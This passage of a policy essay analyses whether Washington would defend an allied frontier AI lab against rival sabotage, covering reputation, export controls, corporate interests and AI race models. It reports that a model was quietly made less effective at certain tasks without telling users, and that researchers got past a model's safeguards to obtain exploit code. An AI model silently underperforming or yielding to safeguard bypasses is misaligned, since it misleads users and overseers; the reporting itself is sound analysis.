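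If a rival attacked openly, Washington would have to explain publicly any decision not to retaliate. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed 31 people. When the United States did not retaliate, the secretary of state, William Rogers, said that powerful countries must show more restraint than weak ones. Yarhi-Milo points out that this could have strengthened America's reputation only if others believed Rogers meant it. They could equally have decided the speech was an excuse. After a deniable attack, Washington would not need to explain itself publicly, and it could punish the attacker privately without proving its case in public.

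The United States would still suffer some damage, because the attacker would know what it had done. Schelling thought the enemy's opinion mattered most, and here the enemy would be the best-informed observer. China could not be sure whether the Americans had failed to identify it or had identified it and let the matter drop, but either would encourage it to try again. The ally might also have suspicions. If it wanted American help, it would have a strong reason to collect and publish evidence, because a public accusation would make it harder for Washington to do nothing. For the same reason, Washington might prefer to keep the investigation secret.

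## Would Washington prefer that the ally had no frontier project?

Concern for its reputation could lead the United States to defend a project it would rather nobody had built. How much it would dislike an ally's project, if at all, determines V, the project's net value to the United States. Washington has several reasons to want few frontier projects in the world, even among allies.

Washington's most obvious reason to prefer that the ally had no frontier project is to protect its own lead, though an ally threatens that lead less than it may seem. If a European lab caught up with the American ones, China would be no closer to either. American companies would have a new competitor and the American military would lose its monopoly on frontier AI, but the governments that gained the technology would be ones the United States has promised to defend.

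Influence over allies probably matters more. In any dispute over tariffs or chip sales to China, a government that runs its hospitals and air force on American models has to consider that Washington could switch those models off. An ally with its own frontier system doesn't have to worry about this, and neither do the countries it sells to. Leicht thinks that even a "fast-follower", a lab that stays some months behind the frontier, slightly reduces American developers' leverage.

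Another lab would also give thieves another target, and a thief who wants a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, needs to get into only one lab. Suppose China has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of four frontier labs in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that it succeeds at one or more of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A fifth lab with equally good security raises that to 41 per cent. If the fifth lab is new, hurried and spread over several countries, and its own risk is 30 per cent, the total is 1 − (0.9⁴ × 0.7), or about 54 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but Washington should probably worry less about how many labs there are than about how well the newest one guards its models. The same goes for misuse, since criminals will use whichever lab's model has the weakest safeguards.

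Finally, an independent project would complicate any agreement with China to limit AI. Washington could make promises for American labs but not for a European one, and Beijing would presumably want the European lab to count against the American total. The Soviet Union made a similar demand about British and French nuclear weapons during the arms talks of the 1970s and 1980s, and the United States refused.

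### What American strategy offers partners

The clearest strategy of this kind is in *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025), by the think tank CNAS. It recommends that the United States keep control of the world's most capable compute, provide partners with "subfrontier" amounts, and help them obtain useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier compute of their own.

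CNAS would keep frontier training in the United States "and its closest allies". It would enlist Britain and Australia as trusted frontier partners because their land and electricity could relieve American shortages. Projects there would be hosted or joint. CNAS also wants safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

The Gulf agreements of May 2025 suggest that Washington cares more about control than about size. According to CNAS, the agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes a five-gigawatt campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Over four years, a country that has no mutual defence treaty with the United States would import 2 million chips, two-thirds of what Leicht's Moonshot would need. Reuters reported at the time that about a fifth of the chips would go to an Emirati company and the rest to American ones.

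Official policy matches the CNAS strategy only in part. The Biden administration came closest to an explicit ceiling in January 2025, when it capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including Poland, a NATO member and now a founder of the European Future AI Initiative. The Trump administration rescinded the caps. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published six days before the CNAS paper, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", to be achieved through sales abroad. According to MeriTalk, the plan directs agencies to help export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies.

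In February 2026 the administration adopted the language of sovereignty, promising allies "sovereign AI technologies" in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that independent nations needed strategic autonomy, as Brookings reports. He advised governments to adopt the best available technology now, while their national champions developed their own. A new programme would fit those champions into American export packages. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, describes this as sovereignty on Washington's terms.

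By June the tone had changed. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty (the push for homegrown AI infrastructure) "backward and counterproductive". Helberg prefers the term "innovation sovereignty", according to Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*.

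Kratsios and Helberg disagree less than their wording suggests, since both want allies to build on American technology. Neither was discussing an allied lab that could match the best American ones. We can therefore only infer that Washington would oppose such a lab, but the inference is reasonable because the US government wants unchallenged dominance.

### Nineteen days in June

Allies learned more from what Washington did in June 2026. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which AI developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. A week later Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws.

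The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

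Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the order's motive, but neither said it was to hold allies back. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, China already had whatever the order kept from it.

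Allies may worry more about how the order was issued than about the motive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department cut off every ally's access to the leading model with a type of private letter that does not need formal approval from the State or Defense departments, which are responsible for America's alliances.

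The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed the American admission that such models could be dangerous, according to WOKV. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Chancellor Merz of Germany hoped for close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also needed to catch up, according to The National (2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the United States was opening an era of using AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the most advanced models.

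Washington eased the controls in stages, starting with American users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) notes that the permission also covered their foreign employees. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models so that they could test them before release.

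The episode is weak evidence that Washington wants to keep allies dependent, because Washington acted hastily over a domestic dispute and reversed itself within three weeks. It is much stronger evidence that allies are dependent and that nobody in the process had to consider them. Helberg gave a kinder explanation of American caution on 25 June, saying that the government released advanced models carefully so that partners would not come under attack (The National, 2026). But an ally could have accepted that explanation and still decided that it needed its own model.

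### Pax Silica and the August letter

On the day Helberg said this, with Fable 5 still switched off, the European Commission signed the declaration of Helberg's main project, Pax Silica, on the EU's behalf (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The American-led group aims to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI models. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as members, along with the EU and Taiwan. Critics object that the group is non-binding, is centred on the United States and does not include Canada. At the same summit, 35 economies signed a separate, largely symbolic statement on AI cooperation.

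Helberg had earlier explained the group's purpose at the Hudson Institute. He said America's opponents were turning supply chains into weapons and using dependency "as a leash". After 12 June, some Europeans might have made the same complaint about their dependence on American models.

In August, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to those 35 signatories. The drafters told the signatories to "choose deliberately" on AI and warned that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China had launched a rival organisation in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials planned to send it or whether they would revise it first.

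An independent European lab would not break the rule as the drafters seem to have meant it, because the rule is aimed at countries that also join China's organisation. But the wording does not name China, and an official who disliked a project designed to replace American models could call it a duplicative initiative. Washington's priority in the draft is to keep partners out of China's camp. An ally that built its own AI and turned down China's would serve that priority, though not in the way Washington had planned.

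### Blocked chips and the coercion shield

Leicht expects much more direct pressure on the Moonshot. The most dangerous form would be a ban on selling it chips, which the United States could easily impose because it has the authority and almost the whole supply comes through one American company. Leicht finds it hard to imagine that a government willing to restrict frontier models would let an allied project buy 3 million chips to build its own. Washington might even sell chips to China and refuse them to allies. One argument for selling to China is that a ban would speed up the development of its chip industry, but this argument doesn't apply to allies, which have no comparable industry to develop.

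Washington could also retaliate in other fields. Leicht mentions security cooperation and trade without going into detail. The natural forms would be tariffs and cuts in intelligence-sharing, and both would do more harm than losing access to a chatbot. The United States could also bribe one member to leave the coalition by offering it large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain would find this especially tempting, and therefore wants members to commit most of their money and talent in advance, with no way to reclaim them if they leave.

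Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against a chip ban. The coalition would threaten to withhold things that American AI companies need, such as raw materials, the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. It would aim the threat at Nvidia as much as at the White House, hoping that Nvidia would lobby for chip sales to continue. The coalition would be asking little of Washington, which would only have to keep allowing them.

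Timing is a weakness of the plan. A chip ban would hurt the project within months, while withholding new chipmaking machines would hurt American labs only gradually, because existing factories would keep running but fail to expand. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, also makes an essential light source in San Diego, which gives Washington a counter-threat. Withholding memory chips would work faster, but the leading foreign makers are South Korean, and Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join. Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet but still thinks the project would collapse without it.

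American protection also depends on American complacency. Leicht hopes that Washington, confident of staying ahead, will tolerate a European project it does not take seriously. Once the project starts to succeed, American intelligence agencies may reconsider, and a rival would become more alarmed at about the same time. The project would therefore most need protection when Washington had begun to see it as a problem, and perhaps soon after the ally had threatened to cut off American chipmaking.

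### How Washington stopped its allies' bombs

The United States has pressed allies to give up a powerful technology before. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy after 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union. Washington used treaties, guarantees, sanctions and threats to pursue this aim with friends as well as enemies. Nuclear weapons let weaker states resist American pressure, and an ally that had them might start a crisis that the United States could not control.

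Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany, explains how the pressure worked. A patron threatens to withdraw military support unless the ally gives up its nuclear ambitions, and promises to stay if the ally complies. This works best when the ally depends heavily on the patron and believes the patron might leave. West Germany needed American troops to hold off the Soviet armies on its border.

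South Korea was in a similar position. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials examined such purchases more closely and worked out what Park was doing. They threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor that South Korea wanted, and made clear that the wider relationship was at risk. Seoul cancelled the French plant in early 1976. A few months later the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, still warned the South Koreans that Washington would review the whole relationship if they went ahead with nuclear weapons.

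Taiwan took longer to stop. It had begun nuclear weapons research after China's first test in 1964 and bought a research reactor from Canada. Its government promised in 1976, under American pressure, not to reprocess nuclear fuel, and the next year Washington demanded that it dismantle the relevant facilities. Taiwan resumed the work in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then forced Taiwan to close the reactor. Taiwan depended on the United States, but its promise was not enough to end the programme without a spy inside it.

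The comparison suggests that Washington could stop many allied AI projects if it wanted to. It controls the essential chips more tightly than it ever controlled reprocessing technology, which South Korea could try to buy from France. However, allies can resist. France built its own bomb despite American disapproval, and the EU today has far more economic power than South Korea had in 1975. Washington would also find it harder to separate threatening purchases from innocent ones, because the chips that train a frontier model also run ordinary software for banks and hospitals, whereas South Korea could run power stations without a reprocessing plant.

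The United States did not invite the ally's enemy to stop the program in any of these cases. It threatened to reduce South Korea's protection against North Korea, but the threat was meant to make Park give way so that the protection could continue.

### A bargain over the ally's head

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons owed much to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower lost influence when other states acquired the bomb, so the two had reason to cooperate to prevent it, even while they competed over almost everything else.

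An AI version would be an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep frontier AI to themselves. The United States would restrain European and Asian labs, and China would limit the spread of its own most capable models. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that Beijing was already considering restricting foreign access to some of them for national security reasons. No source describes such a bargain as under discussion, and it would be harder to keep than the nuclear one because a lab can copy a training method without leaving much trace, whereas inspectors can look for plutonium. China also gains customers when its models spread, while the Soviet Union gained none from the spread of bombs.

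Under such an agreement, an ally would have more reason to fear the United States than China. Washington would restrain the ally itself, probably by refusing it chips, and a Chinese attack would violate the agreement's division of labour. But if the ally refused to stop, Beijing might ask the United States to stand aside while China attacked. This is the most plausible way the American interest in fewer projects could lead Washington to consent to an attack.

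### What an allied project could add

V might also be positive. An allied frontier lab could give the democracies more researchers, a backup in case China crippled the American labs, and a stronger position in competition with China.

The democracies as a whole would gain fewer researchers than it appears. Leicht's plan needs about 150 senior researchers and a technical staff of 3,000, drawn largely from American labs. Leicht describes this hiring as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, because the recruits bring their former employers' methods. The only net gain would be people who would otherwise have left the field or never joined it. The same problem applies to chips as long as production limits the whole industry, since chips that go to Europe are no longer available to American companies.

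Allies can offer land and electricity, which would help the United States if permits and power shortages hold back construction at home, as CNAS warns they could. But Washington can get those benefits from a hosted or joint project without giving up control, as CNAS proposes with Britain and Australia.

An ally's frontier lab would be a valuable backup in a war or after a successful campaign of sabotage. It would be less valuable if it used the same chips and methods as the American labs, because one flaw could then disable them all. A lab under separate command might also refuse to help when Washington needed it.

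The argument about competition with China is more persuasive after June 2026. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that calls for AI sovereignty were multiplying and that much of the world would probably lean towards Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If nervous governments are going to replace some of their American AI anyway, Washington should prefer that they choose a European model, which would not bring a Chinese supplier into their ministries and hospitals. V would then be negative compared with a world that trusted American AI, but positive compared with one that bought from China.

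### Who does the stopping

Washington might not welcome an attack even if V is negative. A chip ban would end the project without killing anyone and leave the chips for American buyers. A Chinese attack might destroy the chips, and the attackers might copy the ally's model first. The attackers would also gain practice in sabotaging data centres, which they could later use against American ones. An attack would also end Washington's chance to seek concessions from China in return for a promise to restrain the ally.

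The inequality R + dV > E leaves these losses out, since it treats a project that the rival has wrecked as if it had simply never succeeded. Let X be the harm to the United States when the rival does the wrecking, apart from any damage to its reputation. Standing aside is then worth pV − (1 − p)X − R, and protecting is worth (p + d)V − (1 − p − d)X − E. Washington should protect the project if

R + d(V + X) > E

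In the earlier example V was −8 and d was 0.5. If X is 5, the middle term rises from −4 to −1.5. For deniable sabotage, where R was 3, the left side rises from −1 to 1.5. Washington still wouldn't risk a serious confrontation, which has an expected cost of 4, but it now has reason to give quiet help that costs less than 1.5. If X were greater than 8, Washington would want the attack to fail even with no reputation at stake.

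Washington wanted China's nuclear programme stopped but later opposed a Soviet strike on it, which shows how much the identity of the attacker can matter. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask Moscow about joint action to stop the programme, but the Soviets were not interested. In 1969, after fighting broke out on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration opposed the idea because a victory over China would have strengthened the Soviet Union, America's main rival. The comparison is imperfect, because China was not an American ally and had tested its first bomb between the two episodes.

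There is also reason to doubt that V could be very negative by the time a rival attacks. An ally cannot reach the frontier today without buying American chips on a huge scale. If the ally has a project that China would think worth attacking, Washington has probably allowed those sales for years, which it would not have done if it were determined to prevent the project. This reasoning does not hold if a coercion shield worked, if the White House never took the project seriously, or if Washington changed its mind after the chips had arrived.

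A Chinese threat to the ally's project might suit Washington better than an attack, because it could help American officials persuade the ally to join an American project instead. They could tell the ally that they can't promise to defend its project and that joining theirs would be safer. Gerzhoy's account of West Germany suggests that a patron's threat to abandon an ally is more persuasive when the enemy looks dangerous. But statements that make the ally doubt American protection may also tempt China to attack, which is the dilemma that Snyder described.

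## Which way do American companies' interests pull?

A president deciding whether to protect an ally's AI project will hear different requests from different American companies. A European frontier lab would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell models, but it would be a customer for Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Amazon run data centres in partner countries and want them defended. Google does all of these things to some extent, and many investors own shares in companies on several sides.

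### What model developers would lose

American developers currently have little to lose to allied competitors. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft) reports that Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. It puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, nearly 40 times Mistral's. The Canadian developer Cohere had revenue of $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

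Leicht's $500 billion Moonshot would be a more serious competitor. Leicht expects it to begin as the main AI supplier to the coalition's governments and its most security-conscious businesses. Member governments might then have to steer other companies towards it, even where American models were available. If the project succeeded at home, it could compete abroad as more reliable than American suppliers and more trusted than Chinese ones. American developers would probably lose pricing power before they lost many customers, since a government with a second supplier can ask the first for a discount.

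American companies would also have to pay more to keep their staff. Leicht proposes offering senior researchers $5 to $8 million a year each and spending at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits gave up. Google is especially exposed because its main AI lab, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London. If Britain joined the coalition, researchers there could change employers without moving house.

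The developers already try to stop customers from using their models to build competitors. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic has a similar rule and went further when it released Fable 5 in June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation on new measures that make the model less effective at tasks such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. It expected the measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, Fortune (2026) reports, and after complaints it agreed to make the limits visible.

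A rule against helping competitors applies to a lab in Paris as well as one in Beijing, although The Next Web (2026) describes Anthropic's restrictions as an attempt to keep out Chinese labs. Such a rule could affect the Moonshot, which would need foreign AI agents for about its first 18 months. Leicht suggests that OpenAI might sell the Moonshot access to look less hostile to competitors than Anthropic. OpenAI would have to make an exception to its own terms, but it might do so because American developers also compete with one another for allied customers. At the start of July, the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

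These rules protect the developers' products, but they are poor evidence that the developers want Washington to stop allied labs. At least one developer has focused its public advocacy on restraining China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter controls on China's access to chips so that democracies keep their lead, which it credits to Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch companies as well as American ones. A European frontier lab would fit that argument, even if Anthropic would rather not compete with it.

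### Nvidia as an advocate

Leicht hopes that Nvidia will argue for the project in Washington. Nvidia likes having many buyers, and Leicht thinks it has much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. It would also have an easier case to make, because a chip does no harm by itself, whereas a frontier model can be dangerous as soon as someone uses it. Officials who wanted to block the chips as a security risk would first have to believe that the project might succeed. The coercion shield would give Nvidia another reason to help.

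The order would be large, though Nvidia has larger ones. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres comes to roughly $70 to $75 billion a year. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The project would spend about a ninth as much each year as these companies, Nvidia's main American customers. But some of them are also becoming Nvidia's competitors, as Anthropic notes that Google and Amazon are rapidly increasing production of their own AI chips. An allied project would have no chip of its own, so Nvidia might value its order more than the size suggests.

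The US government has twice made export decisions that Nvidia wanted. Nvidia publicly opposed the Biden administration's caps on chip sales, and the Trump administration later rescinded them, which helped allies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but it reversed itself in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. Neither episode proves that Nvidia's lobbying was decisive.

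Huang has also spent years telling governments that every country needs "sovereign AI". OpenAI uses similar language for its OpenAI for Countries programme, in which governments help to build local data centres and offer their citizens OpenAI's products. Both approaches involve buying the company's products, but only Nvidia's allows an ally to train its own frontier model.

Leicht doubts that Nvidia's support would last, because the company might lose influence or not have enough chips for all its best customers. A shortage would weaken Leicht's plan considerably, because Nvidia would lose almost nothing from a ban on sales to Europe if it could sell every chip elsewhere. Nvidia would fight hardest for the project if American demand slumped, but a slump would also make European parliaments less willing to spend $500 billion on AI.

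### Who owns the allied labs?

Even the labs that allies describe as sovereign have American shareholders. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September with the investment firm PSG Equity and an EU-backed fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm, funds managed by BlackRock, and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Another shareholder is Hillspire, the family office of Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper that coined MAIM.

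The American investors do not appear to control Mistral. The Dutch machine maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 by investing €1.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Mistral*. At a valuation of €11.7 billion, that bought about 11 per cent of the company.

Cohere has a similar mixture of owners. Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, reports that the German retailer Schwarz Group is leading a round of up to C$7 billion, which would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion. Nvidia and Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, are investors. Ottawa will contribute up to C$1.6 billion in stages. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere has also agreed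 to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. If regulators approve the merger, the company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Canada and Germany, both NATO members, will have a direct interest in its safety.

Gulf governments also own small parts of the American labs whose computing they want to host. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

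An investor with shares in both the ally's AI company and an American competitor could gain or lose from an attack on the ally's company. Lightspeed, for example, has invested in both Mistral and Anthropic. At September's valuations, a fund that owned 1 per cent of each would have $240 million in Mistral shares and $9.65 billion in Anthropic shares. If an attack destroyed Mistral, the fund would break even if Anthropic's value rose by about 2.5 per cent. If the attack frightened investors and Anthropic's value fell by 2.5 per cent instead, the fund would lose about $480 million in total. It would therefore care less about Mistral than about how the attack affected the rest of the industry.

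### From trade policy to war

Nvidia's lobbying successes all concern exports, which companies usually lobby on. Companies also lobby against allied regulation. Meta, for instance, refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. A president can grant an export licence and withdraw it a month later, but Americans may die defending an ally, and a chief executive has no special claim to be heard on whether to take that risk.

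A case from 1973 suggests that even powerful companies can lose this kind of argument. During that October's war in the Middle East, the heads of the four American oil companies with stakes in Aramco warned President Nixon that more military aid to Israel would harm American interests in the Arab world. Nixon airlifted large amounts of weapons to Israel anyway, and Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to the United States. Nixon probably cared less about the companies' profits than about the Soviet Union arming the other side.

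Guatemala is a better example of corporate influence. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow its government, which had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm with close ties to senior US officials. Historians still disagree about how much the company mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. The United States was also acting against a country that had seized American property, so the case is more relevant to hosted projects than to independent ones.

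If companies do influence the decision, they will not necessarily argue for standing aside just because the ally's project is a commercial rival. A developer might welcome a European competitor's failure but still be alarmed if it were bombed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out with Iran, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model of a long war, insurers charge data centres there 1 per cent of their construction and equipment costs each year.

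If the fear of attack spread and insurers charged 1 per cent on the $670 billion that American companies are spending this year, the bill would be $6.7 billion a year. Taking all of Mistral's customers would bring in about $1 billion. But insurers would probably treat Texas as much safer than Abu Dhabi. If they charged 0.1 per cent, the bill would be $670 million, and a developer that cared only about money might accept that to gain Mistral's customers.

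Covert sabotage would alarm the companies less, because insurers can't react to an attack that nobody knows about. But if Mistral's competitors suspected sabotage, they would want to know how it worked, since their own clusters might use the same chips and software. They might therefore support a quiet investigation without wanting Washington to confront China.

### Two data centres in the Netherlands

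Suppose a Chinese missile destroys a 100-megawatt American-owned data centre in the Netherlands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site of that size in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life and, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, so the owner may have to bear the loss. It will ask Washington for compensation, air defences at its other sites and some assurance that this won't happen again. It may not ask for retaliation, because its remaining European data centres are just as easy to hit. Amazon already faced this situation in 2026, when its Gulf sites came under attack.

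Now suppose the missile hits an independent Dutch lab with the same number of Nvidia chips. The lab has already paid for them, so Nvidia loses nothing on the destroyed chips and may receive an order for replacements. It loses money only if the project cancels later deliveries. If the Moonshot bought its 3 million chips at a steady rate over four years, an attack that ended the project after one year would cancel 2.25 million of them, while one after three years would cancel 750,000. In a tight market, Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else. Nvidia therefore has good reason to defend the project's right to buy chips, but much less reason to defend the building that houses them.

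Nvidia might even oppose the American response. One obvious way to punish China without force would be to tighten controls on the chips it can buy, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic already wants tighter controls. After an attack, Anthropic, the project's competitor, might therefore support punishing China while Nvidia, the project's main advocate in Washington, argued for restraint. This is an inference from what the two companies sell and have lobbied for, and a strike that killed people might change both positions.

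An American company and an ally's AI project may use the same data centres. In July Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe for its own AI development and cloud services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. A strike on that infrastructure could interrupt Microsoft's services as well as Mistral's research. An ally could use such deals to draw the United States into protecting it, much as Chiang Kai-shek used his troops on Quemoy. But the ally would have to rent out chips that its own project needed, and Microsoft, unlike Chiang's soldiers, could leave once a rival made threats.

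## Would fear of an unsafe race lead Washington to stand aside?

A president who left an ally's project undefended would want a better public reason than protecting the market share of American companies, and the obvious one is safety. If developers in a race give up caution to stay ahead, each additional competitor makes an accident more likely. On this view, a rival that wrecked an ally's project would make the race slightly safer for everyone, including the United States.

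### What another competitor does to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

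A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward competitors. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners in deciding who wins, so a team gains little by cutting them.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

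se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams. In a crowded race each team will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins carelessly, while the advantage from a little extra speed stays the same.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

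| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, but a fourth competitor raises the risk by 17 percentage points in the left-hand column and only 8 in the right-hand one. The situation of real labs is probably closer to the right-hand column, because anyone can test the models that competitors release.

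When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second team. Extra teams raise the risk because, when capabilities are drawn at random, the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. But a newcomer that everyone knows to be far behind has no effect. If the leading lab is 0.4 ahead of the second and 1.2 ahead of a European lab, and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, as it would if the European lab did not exist.

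Adding teams can even make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 10 and e = 1, a third team lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat two opponents than one.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. In the left-hand column, halving enmity (e) reduces the risk with four teams from 50 per cent to zero. Europeans presumably mind an American success less than China does, though probably more than they did before Washington cut off their access to Fable 5 in June. In the model, every pair of teams has the same enmity, so it can't show what happens when a friendly competitor joins a hostile race.

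A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models how fast labs choose to develop AI. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much compute they may use for research would stretch this to 69 months. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the more dangerous version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the labs race and about 4 per cent under the common rule.

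Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they are not evidence of how dangerous the real race is. Gan's results on adding labs are more informative. If the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, each new lab makes the others race harder. If each lab adds a fixed danger of its own, the labs may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

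### Trust between two states, and among three

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to governments. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every army would probably also improve faster than the methods for controlling it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

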